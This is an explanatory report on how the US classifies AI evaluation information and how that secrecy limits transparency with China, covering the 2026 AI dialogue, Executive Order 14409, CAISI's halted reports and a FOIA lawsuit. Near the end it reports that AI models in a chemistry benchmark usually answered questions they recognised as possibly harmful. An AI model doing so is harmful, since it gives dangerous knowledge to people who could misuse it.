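# Classified AI information and transparency between rival states

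## What governments learn from AI companies and what rival states want to know

Governments learn about advanced AI models from what companies publish and from non-public sources: security testing, military contracts and intelligence agencies. Some of the non-public information is classified, so a government's own rules may forbid it to share facts that would reassure a rival state about its AI.

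In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Executive Order 14409 (2026) makes the benchmarks and danger thresholds for the US government's own tests secret.

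Governments classify information, or formally mark it as secret, when its release could damage national security. In the United States, only authorized officials can make the initial decision, and they choose a level (confidential, secret or top secret) based on how much damage they expect. Anyone who handles the information needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it. Other rules restrict information that isn't classified. Agencies and contractors must protect "controlled unclassified information" under law or policy, and export controls require a license before certain technical information reaches a foreign country or person, even if it is unclassified.

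Interstate transparency is when one government deliberately tells another about its own capabilities, activities or safeguards. It differs from openness to the public because a government can tell a rival privately what it tells nobody else, and it excludes whatever the rival learns by spying. A confidence-building measure is an arrangement, such as a notification or a data exchange, meant to reduce mistrust and miscalculation between states, and it need not limit what either side builds. The standard example is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the new AI incident channel to that hotline.

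### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials had held one formal meeting on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. It went poorly as a technical exchange. The US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. More than two years passed without official talks, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given the pace of the technology and the growing number of incidents.

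Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first exchange took place in September during a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the formal agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly matching sentences about it. The White House promised a further exchange "by" November, while the Chinese State Council promised one "in" November. The White House also wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

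At the same summit the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Berkowitz could not establish which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel, or what a notice would contain. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

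Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese research center where Xiao is deputy director, says that when major powers already distrust each other, one could easily interpret a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation. Prompt notice of an incident gives the other side another explanation before it reaches its own conclusion.

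Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes warm gestures amid friction over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said the next day that the meeting had produced a pledge about AI in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions he gave of the pledge: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second is narrower because it does not address smaller operations.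 Either version covers more than the nuclear statement from Lima, but neither government has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

It remains unconfirmed whether delegations held the separate AI session due in November. In the account of Shenzhen that AsiaOne reported, Bessent covered the military pledge, chips and trade but mentioned no session of the dialogue or exchange of testing practices. Brookings, a Washington think tank, scheduled an online discussion for November 23, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were taking the dialogue and the channel forward. Its announcement included no results either. The public record so far consists of commitments to talk, to open a channel and to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these commitments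 requires either government to disclose anything about a particular model. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What a rival would want to know

If the talks get as far as testing, each delegation will have many possible questions and mixed motives for asking them. A state may want information for reassurance, to lower its fear of attack, accident or surprise, or for advantage, to help it build a better model, steal one, or defeat the other side's. Most of the facts at issue serve both purposes.

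| Kind of information | Use for reassurance | Use for advantage | Wanted mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | How dangerous a model is, and whether its government knows | How far ahead the model is, and at which skills | Both |
| Test questions | Whether the test was a serious one | Practice material for the rival's own models; hints about weapons work | Advantage |
| Danger thresholds | When the other government would step in | How much capability that government thinks it can defend against | Both |
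| Incidents | Whether some harm was an accident or an attack | Which weakness led to it | Reassurance |
| Safeguards | How hard the model is to misuse or steal | How to get around them | Both |
| Model weights | Direct checking of any claim about the model | Possession of the model | Advantage |
| Computing resources | An upper limit on how much training is under way | Targets for sabotage, theft or trade restrictions | Both |
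| Military uses | Whether people control the use of force | What the systems can do in a war | Both |

Weights are the clearest case. They are the numbers that training fixes inside a model, and whoever has them, along with enough chips, can run the model. A rival that held them could verify every claim about what the model does, at the price of the owner having given the model away. (Some companies publish their weights, and then the question does not arise.)

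Test scores and test questions are harder to separate than the table suggests. A foreign official can learn almost nothing from a report that a model solved 30 percent of the tasks on an unnamed hacking test without knowing how hard the tasks were, how many attempts the model had and whether its safeguards were switched on. Sharing the full test would provide these details, but a developer could train its model on the questions until the model's scores meant nothing, and questions about biological weapons can reveal which steps experts consider difficult. A description of the testing method would reveal more than a score but less than the full test. Bessent's phrase "best practices" would fit an exchange of such descriptions, in which each side explained how it tests models without giving any results. This might improve testing in both countries without revealing what either has built.

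A danger threshold is the score or ability at which a government starts to treat a model as a security risk. A rival that knows the threshold can predict when the other government will intervene and compare the threshold with its own. If a government sets its threshold at the ability to break into a certain type of industrial network, the rival can probably also infer something about how well the government thinks those networks would withstand an attack. Developers who know the exact threshold may try to keep their models just below it.

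A rival could learn nearly as much about the possible scale of a state's AI training from a rough national total of advanced chips as from an exact count. The addresses of the data centers would add little to that estimate but would be very useful to a saboteur. States have less room to be approximate about military uses. To show that an officer approves each strike, a state would have to describe part of its command system, which is the sort of detail that armed forces protect most closely. Checking compliance with the Shenzhen pledge would therefore require states to reveal unusually sensitive information.

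True information can also alarm a rival. A Chinese official who learned that an unreleased American model could break into well-defended networks would have more reason to worry. Bessent would probably take the same fact as good news, since he told CNBC that the American lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. So a government might keep a test score from a rival because it expects the truth to make matters worse, whether or not the score is classified.

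### How the US government gets the information

The best-documented channel runs through a civilian agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact with the US government for testing. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

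Developers often give CAISI access to versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The ordinary version of a model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, which hides how well it could have done the job. Testing the less restricted version lets evaluators measure abilities that customers and foreign governments cannot discover by using the public product. Evaluators can do this over a remote connection, so developers do not have to hand over the weights.

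Staff from elsewhere in the government may join these evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Findings from the Commerce Department can therefore reach people who do secret work, and their knowledge can shape the next test. The May agreements also "support testing in classified environments", meaning facilities and computer systems approved for secret work. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* goes further, reporting that the models will undergo testing in such environments. NIST's wording allows for this testing but doesn't specify how many of the evaluations happen there. Any claim about how much of the government's knowledge is secret depends heavily on that proportion.

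CAISI also studies foreign models and has published its findings at least once. It examined the Chinese model DeepSeek and found it weaker than American models in several areas, including accuracy, security and cost efficiency. Governments therefore do not always keep the results of national-security testing secret, though they can more easily publish weaknesses in a rival's models than in domestic ones.

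Defense and intelligence contracts are the other main channel. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A military customer learns things that a tester does not, such as how a model performs on the department's own data, which tasks commanders trust it with and where it fails. Much of that knowledge concerns military operations and would be sensitive whatever software was involved. Intelligence agencies are also customers, but they separately collect information about what foreign laboratories are building and who is trying to steal from American ones. With that information, they have to protect their sources and methods as well as the facts themselves.

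### The argument that secrecy blocks transparency

Put together, these channels suggest an argument that a government which relies on them pays for its knowledge with a loss of openness. It has four premises:

1. Much of what a government knows about advanced AI models, beyond the public record, comes through defense and intelligence channels.
2. Information that comes this way becomes classified or controlled.
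3. That status prevents the government from releasing the information to a rival.
4. No version that the government could release would tell the rival enough.

Therefore, reliance on these channels makes a state less able to be transparent.

CAISI is a civilian agency, which is an obvious problem for the claim about defense and intelligence channels. If its work in ordinary offices produces most of what the US government knows about unreleased models, those channels matter too little to support the claim. But CAISI's civilian status makes little difference if the important results come from classified facilities.

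Whether information becomes secret because it passed through a sensitive channel is a legal question. If a company runs a test itself, records the score and then shares it with an official, it is far from obvious that the score becomes secret or that the company must stop talking about it. Governments can also release secret information. They can declassify it, which opens it to everyone unless another rule restricts it, or authorize its disclosure to one foreign government while keeping it secret from everyone else. In practice, disclosure to a rival depends on who holds that power and whether they would ever use it for a rival.

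The last premise depends on what counts as "enough". A short notice may persuade a rival that a cyber incident was an accident, but it would take far more to persuade it that an unreleased model is safe, or that a human approves every strike. The argument could easily hold for test questions and fail for incidents, so it has to be judged separately for each kind of information.

Whether a government bound by secrecy rules is "less able" to share what it knows, as the conclusion says, depends on what it is compared with. It has less freedom to share than a government that has the same knowledge from open sources. But if the government could not promise to protect what it learned, companies might refuse to lend it unreleased models with the safeguards removed. It would then know less and have correspondingly less to tell a rival.

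## When information about a private company's model becomes classified

Under US law, whether information about an AI model is classified depends less on the channel through which the government gets it than on who produced it, what it is about and whether an official thinks its release would do damage. An agency's report on a company's model can be secret even if the model is not. These rules complicate the argument that secrecy blocks transparency, which assumes that information about a model becomes classified or controlled when a government gets it through a defense or intelligence channel.

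Most of the rules come from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. As of July 2026, the binding regulations in *Classified National Security Information* (2010), published in the government's online edition of federal rules (eCFR), still cited the order as their authority.

### Four conditions

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is secret. An official can make that decision only if four conditions hold:

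1. The official has the authority to classify information.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it.
3. The information concerns at least one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Few people have this authority. The president and vice president have it, and the president names other officials by title, as Obama did in the Federal Register's *Original Classification Authority* (2010). They can delegate it in writing, but an engineer who tests models for an agency would not normally have it. If the engineer or a contractor produces something new that seems to need protection, they must guard it and send it to an agency with the right authority, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify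 it.

The list of subjects excludes very little about advanced AI. It includes weapons systems, intelligence methods, codebreaking, weapons of mass destruction and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". It also includes the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that bear on national security, which easily covers a test of how well a model can hack.

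The damage condition is also fairly easy to meet. Under the regulations in eCFR, the official doesn't have to write down the expected damage when classifying information, but must be able to defend the decision in writing if someone later challenges it.

For private AI, the condition about ownership and control matters most because a company's information may not meet it. If a company trains a model with its own money and staff, the government does not own the weights and did not produce or order them. eCFR's *Reporting and Definitions* defines "control" as the authority of the agency that originates information, or of its successor, to regulate access to it. An agency that borrows a copy of the model did not originate it, so having the copy on its servers is not enough. The agency could still argue that a contract giving it power over who sees the model amounts to control, but the definition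 makes that argument hard to win.

The Department of Defense's classification manual, *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), is more explicit. Officials generally may not classify the results of a company's independent research if the company had no access to related classified information, unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in the results or the company asks the government to classify them. A company that makes this request remains the owner. If the company refuses to go through security clearance and the government acquires no interest, the information stays unclassified. The manual matters for AI testing because the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in codebreaking and cyber operations, is part of the department.

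Civilian agencies face the same limit. NASA's regulation *Proprietary information* (1979, amended 2013) covers a proposal that NASA declines to support but thinks would deserve secrecy "if it were under Government jurisdiction". NASA should tell the company to protect the proposal as though it were classified while another part of the government gives an advisory opinion. The wording implies that NASA can't classify a proposal on its own just from having read it.

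The ownership condition still lets the government classify a lot of AI information. An agency's own evaluation of a private model meets the condition because the government produced it, and a special version of a model built under a defense contract meets it because the company produced it for the government. Whether a company's work can be classified therefore often depends on the terms of its contract, including who pays for the work and who owns the result.

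### Levels, copies and combinations

Information can be classified as confidential if any damage is expected, as secret if the expected damage is serious and as top secret if it is "exceptionally grave". An official with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

The official also sets a date or event that will end the secrecy. If no earlier date is suitable, the period is usually ten years, and the maximum is normally 25. These periods are long for AI, where a leading model can become obsolete in a year or two. The official could instead tie the end of secrecy to an event, such as the public release of a better model.

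Most classified documents result from derivative classification, in which someone repeats or restates information that is already secret and marks the new document to match. This does not require original classification authority. If an agency has classified a model's test score, an analyst who mentions the score in a memo must mark that part as classified. The analyst should also mark which parts are unclassified, so that the rest of the memo need not be treated as secret.

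Analysts often rely on a classification guide, an official list of which facts about a subject are secret, at what level, and for how long. A guide must specify precisely which facts need protection and why. Agencies were using more than 2,000 guides when Obama signed the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy.

A classification guide can determine whether AI results are classified before anyone has produced them. If it lists "scores from cyber evaluations" as secret, every evaluator who records such a score must mark it secret, even if it is unremarkable, without making a new judgment about whether disclosing it would cause damage. Guides are meant to create this consistency, but it also means that one badly drafted line can affect every later test.

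Officials can also classify a combination of unclassified facts if it reveals a connection that the separate facts do not. This is called classification by compilation. For example, an agency might openly mention the dates of its tests, the companies it works with and the types of network it worries about, but a document that matched these details could reveal which model the agency considers a threat to which network. An analyst can mark the document if a classification guide already covers that connection, but must refer a new connection to an official with original classification authority.

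A combination of facts must still meet the order's other conditions, including ownership or control. If a journalist gathers public facts about AI testing and works out something sensitive, that alone does not allow the government to classify the result under the order. The same is true when a company combines facts about its own model.

### Limits on classification

Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to spare a person or organization embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency could not properly classify a poor safety result to protect the developer from embarrassment, or a good one to keep it from helping the developer sell its model. But an official with an improper motive could probably also describe some damage to national security, which would make the motive hard to prove.

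The White House order also bars classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This should protect general work on how neural networks learn, or on why their answers change with the wording of a question. It gives much less protection to a study of whether a model can hack a power company, because the link to national security is clear. It is less clear whether the bar covers research on training methods, since the same method may improve a model's performance in biology, hacking and ordinary office work. The protection would be strongest for a result with no particular application yet.

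If officials have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified, but the order does not let anyone enforce that rule in court.

### Two laws that reach private work

The ownership condition does not apply to nuclear secrets, which Executive Order 13526 leaves to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and other special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes whatever the government has declassified or removed from the category. Information on these subjects can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government, so lawyers often call it "born secret".

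The government tested that power against the press in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had written an article for the political magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He relied on public sources, interviews and visits to nuclear facilities. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and in March 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine from publishing it. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article that November.

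No appeals court decided whether the government can constitutionally treat privately developed ideas as secret from the moment they are created. The case showed that one judge would enforce the law against a private author, at least for a few months and on the subject of hydrogen bombs. It also showed that an injunction achieves little once someone else can work out the same facts.

Hacking skill could not bring a general-purpose model under the Act, since hacking is not one of the subjects in the definition. The weights of a model that a weapons laboratory had trained on secret bomb designs might well contain Restricted Data. The case is less clear if a company trained a model on public text and the model then worked out an undisclosed detail of a weapon. Read literally, the Act could cover the model's answer, but it is unclear whether it would also cover the weights, because the detail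 emerges from them only when someone asks the right question. If a court held that it covers the weights, the government could restrict an entire commercial model because of a few of its possible answers.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications, including those for inventions the government does not own. The Patent Office shows defense agencies the applications that may be sensitive. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation and faces criminal penalties for deliberately disclosing the invention.

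A secrecy order on a patent application is a separate restriction from classification. Under the Department of Defense manual, staff should classify an application under a secrecy order only if its contents warrant classification. Other applications under these orders may need to be handled as controlled unclassified information.

This law could cover a new training method, a chip design or a technique for making models better at finding software flaws, if someone applied for a patent on it. It would rarely cover the weights of a finished model, because a company has little reason to put them in a patent application. Companies can also protect a method as a trade secret and never apply for a patent. Neither law gives the government a general power to make a private AI model secret, although each could affect particular models or techniques.

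### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose a company trains a model with its own money and lends it to an intelligence agency under an agreement that lets the company keep ownership. The agency gives the model 100 secret cyber tasks, such as finding a way into a simulated government network. The model solves 37. The agency treats any model that solves 30 or more as a security risk, and that threshold is secret. The figures are invented, but the setting is realistic because the White House order on AI from June 2026 calls for a "classified benchmarking process".

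| Information | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unclassified | The company made them and still owns them |
| Company's own test results | Unclassified | The company produced them without access to related secrets |
| Agency's tasks | Classified | The agency wrote them, and they may reveal weaknesses in real networks |
| Threshold of 30 | Classified | An agency official set it and decided that it was secret |
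| Score of 37 | Probably classified | The agency produced it, but a guide or an official must make it secret |
| Fact that the test took place | Depends on the agency | Some agencies announce their testing, while others may need to hide it |

A company's model weights stay unclassified even if an agency has kept a copy in a secret facility. Security staff would probably treat the agency's copy as classified because of the computer it was on, but that would not affect the company's copies. If the agency trained the model further on secret files, it could classify the resulting weights, which might contain some of those secrets.

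Unclassified weights are not necessarily free to travel. The company can keep them as a trade secret, and export controls may apply to them.

The score is the most debatable item. It doesn't restate any of the tasks, so it isn't automatically secret because they are. If the agency's classification guide lists test scores as secret, the evaluator follows the guide. Otherwise an official with original classification authority has to decide what damage disclosing the score of 37 could do. The official might argue that it would help a rival judge whether the model was worth stealing, though a score reveals little without the tasks.

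Publishing scores could also expose the threshold. Suppose the agency published the scores of several models and said which ones it considered a security risk. If a model with 28 was below the threshold and a model with 31 was not, the threshold would have to be 29, 30 or 31. A few more results could show which. The agency could avoid this by publishing only the scores or only its verdicts. The risk is therefore a better reason to keep some combinations of scores and verdicts secret than to keep every score secret.

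Whether the test itself is secret depends largely on who ran it. CAISI's public announcements about its testing seem to have done no obvious harm. An intelligence agency may have more reason to hide a test, for example if the choice of model would show which foreign network it was preparing to defend or attack. It may also want to hide the company's involvement. Under the White House order on classification, an organization can be a "confidential source" if it gives the government national security information expecting confidentiality.

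### Telling the company its score

Now suppose the agency classifies the score and shares it with the company. Under the Department of Defense manual, an employee can be told the score only if they have a clearance, need the score for authorized government work, and have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

The model's weights and the test results the company had before the briefing remain unclassified, and the company can still discuss them. But its employees can't publish the score, even in paraphrase, such as by saying that the model "solved more than a third of a secret government test." If someone leaks the score to a newspaper, it stays classified and the employees remain bound by their agreements.

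The status of tests that the company runs later is less certain. The Pentagon's protection for private research applies only to work done without "prior or current access" to associated classified information. If the briefed engineers also learn which types of task the model failed, and write similar tasks to find out why, they can no longer rely on that protection. The results would not automatically be classified, because the executive order still requires that the government own, produce or control them. But the agency could argue that the new tasks restate what it told the engineers, and that anyone who describes them is disclosing classified information.

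The strength of that argument would depend on how much the agency had revealed. An engineer could copy almost nothing from the number 37 but a great deal from an account of each failed task. A company could reduce the risk by keeping dated records of its earlier tests and assigning its public testing to people who were not at the briefing. This would be harder for a small company, where the same few people may attend briefings and run the public tests. The wider duties of companies that hold clearances come from contracts and industrial security rules as well as from the executive order.

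Classification leaves a large gap in this example because the government's score can be secret even when very similar information is available from the company. Suppose the company found in its own test that its model could solve 40 percent of a well-known set of hacking problems. That result would be unclassified, and the public could look at the problems. A rival might learn more from that result than from the secret score.

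### Do officials classify too much?

Critics argue that officials routinely go beyond the formal conditions for classification, and some of the evidence comes from inside the government. In 2004, Carol Haave, then a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that about half of classification decisions went too far. Her figure was an estimate, and nobody has a reliable count for the whole system.

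*It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 article from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the last government-wide totals for classification decisions. In 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions per original. The office that oversees classification then stopped publishing such totals because the agencies' data was so poor. The figures show how far an original decision can spread, but not how many of the decisions were wrong. The institute, which campaigns for more openness, also reports that the State Department often approves a document for release and the CIA then insists that it stay secret, in which case at least one of them must be misjudging the risk.

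Presidents and Congress have tried several times to reduce over-classification. In the 1990s, a bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan found a deeply rooted "culture of secrecy" and asked Congress to write the classification rules into law. Congress mostly ignored that recommendation, though it passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. President Trump later told agencies to check whether their policies led them to classify more than necessary, according to ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*. The amount of classified material is still growing, at least at the Pentagon. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) describes a system that officials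 hope will make it easier to manage.

Officials' incentives explain much of this overclassification. Someone who releases a real secret can lose a job or a clearance and may face prosecution. The executive order also allows punishment for classifying too much. But the Knight First Amendment Institute wants Congress to add financial penalties for leaders whose agencies do it habitually, and rewards for staff who successfully challenge a classification. Its proposal implies that the existing penalties do little to deter excessive secrecy.

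Classifying information also takes less effort than challenging its classification. An official doesn't have to describe in writing the damage that disclosure would likely cause, and an analyst who combines several secret sources must apply the longest period of secrecy among them. People with authorized access can challenge a decision, but the agency has 60 days to give a first response, and the information stays secret in the meantime. Outside researchers may be the best judges of whether an AI result is already common knowledge, but they can't use this procedure because they don't have access.

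Officials have serious reasons to be cautious about releasing information. They can later release something they wrongly kept secret, but they can rarely undo a wrongful release. The government can reclassify released information only if it can recover it without drawing much attention, which is almost impossible once the information is online. Officials may also not know what a rival has already learned, so a detail that looks harmless could give the rival the one fact it was missing. Foreign governments also share information partly because they trust the United States to protect it, and the order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of what they share causes damage.

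These reasons are persuasive for the agency's 100 tasks, which could show an attacker how to break into a real network. They are weaker for a bare score, and weaker still for the fact that a civilian office tested a model everyone knows about. But a guide that covers all "AI evaluation information" would treat all three the same way. Agencies must review their guides at least every five years. In that time a developer may release many new models, and evaluators would apply the old guide to each one unless the agency updated it sooner.

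## How the United States made its frontier AI tests secret in 2026

President Trump ordered a classified process for testing AI models in June 2026. Over the next five months, his administration also stopped CAISI's public reports and refused to release its rules for reviewing new models, although an official had called the rules unclassified. These decisions are a good test of the premise that defense and intelligence channels make information classified or controlled, because much of what the government withheld came from a civilian agency or was its own paperwork.

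### What the June order requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Much of the text, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, concerns the defense of American computers against hackers. Section 3 concerns the testing of AI models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to set up a process with five steps:

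1. The agencies develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", the organizations that receive it early.
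5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily, and section 3 does not authorize a licensing scheme. The section covers only cyber capabilities, so a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is not part of the classified process.

The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but it is unclear which determination this means. The phrase comes straight after the instruction to set a threshold, so on a strict reading the director decides only how capable a covered model has to be. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the wording to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to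 two White House officials that the director also decides when to share assessments. The clause on sharing assessments doesn't specify who decides this, though Budd may be right in practice if the NSA does most of the testing. CISA may not be able to do much testing, since it has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute.

Under section 3, the agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The section classifies the process but does not explicitly classify every result. If every result were secret, agencies could share them only with people with clearances, which would exclude most academic researchers. The section may therefore allow agencies to release some results in unclassified form, or it may mean only researchers with clearances.

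The 30 days of access come with requirements for confidentiality and nondisclosure. The order doesn't specify who must keep what confidential, but the same clause requires protection for intellectual property, so some of the requirements presumably protect developers against leaks by the government. If so, the government could declassify a fact about a model and still be obliged to the developer not to disclose it.

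Section 3 neither names any foreign government, allied or rival, as a recipient nor forbids sharing with one, so the ordinary disclosure rules still apply. A foreign government might become a trusted partner, since the order does not define the term. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any would qualify. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

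### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy for the White House. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

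Budd's letter cites two earlier CAISI reports on DeepSeek's models, one from September 2025 and one on DeepSeek V4 Pro from May 2026. Budd valued this work because it publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it had probably kept most of its findings private even before the halt.

The agency had not resumed publishing its reports by November 8, when the Associated Press described its condition in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The agency had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,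 or CAISSI.

Some of the agency's work on dangerous abilities still reaches the public through a private partner. In late October, more than four months after the Journal reported the halt, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the agency. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Even when a model recognized that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered anyway.

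Neither Gizmodo nor the Associated Press describes CAISI's unpublished reports as classified. The White House can tell an agency not to publish a report without classifying it. Officials could later withdraw that instruction, though they might still have to honor promises to the companies involved. Giving such an instruction is also easier than classifying a report, because nobody has to identify damage to national security.

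### An unclassified framework that stayed private

On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time. The official would not describe its contents and said that calling things unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified at that point, but the framework was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

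The next day, officials went over the framework with a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Axios reported that the White House planned to give the details only to companies taking part. The order did not require the White House to publish them.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects press reports of leaked details, which rely on people briefed at White House meetings. According to these reports, the framework covers only closed models, which their developers do not release for others to run, with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. Officials from several parts of the administration review each model for 30 days. During that time, the developer keeps the model in a high-security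 environment, restricts its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. The framework apparently does not define "advanced" or "threaten national security" precisely, so even a company that has read it may need to ask whether its model is covered.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sent the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse that government and industry use to find and fix software flaws. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

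Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) sought the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for giving anyone access to a model, and stated that the group did not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The suit therefore tested whether the government would release the unclassified parts of a partly secret program.

Two weeks later the White House science office released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. But the administration later refused to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information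 on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal came in a letter of October 30 from the cyber director's office, on behalf of all four agencies. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the letter and its list of documents. The agencies had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full:

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
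|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information; internal deliberations and legal privileges |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal privileges |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

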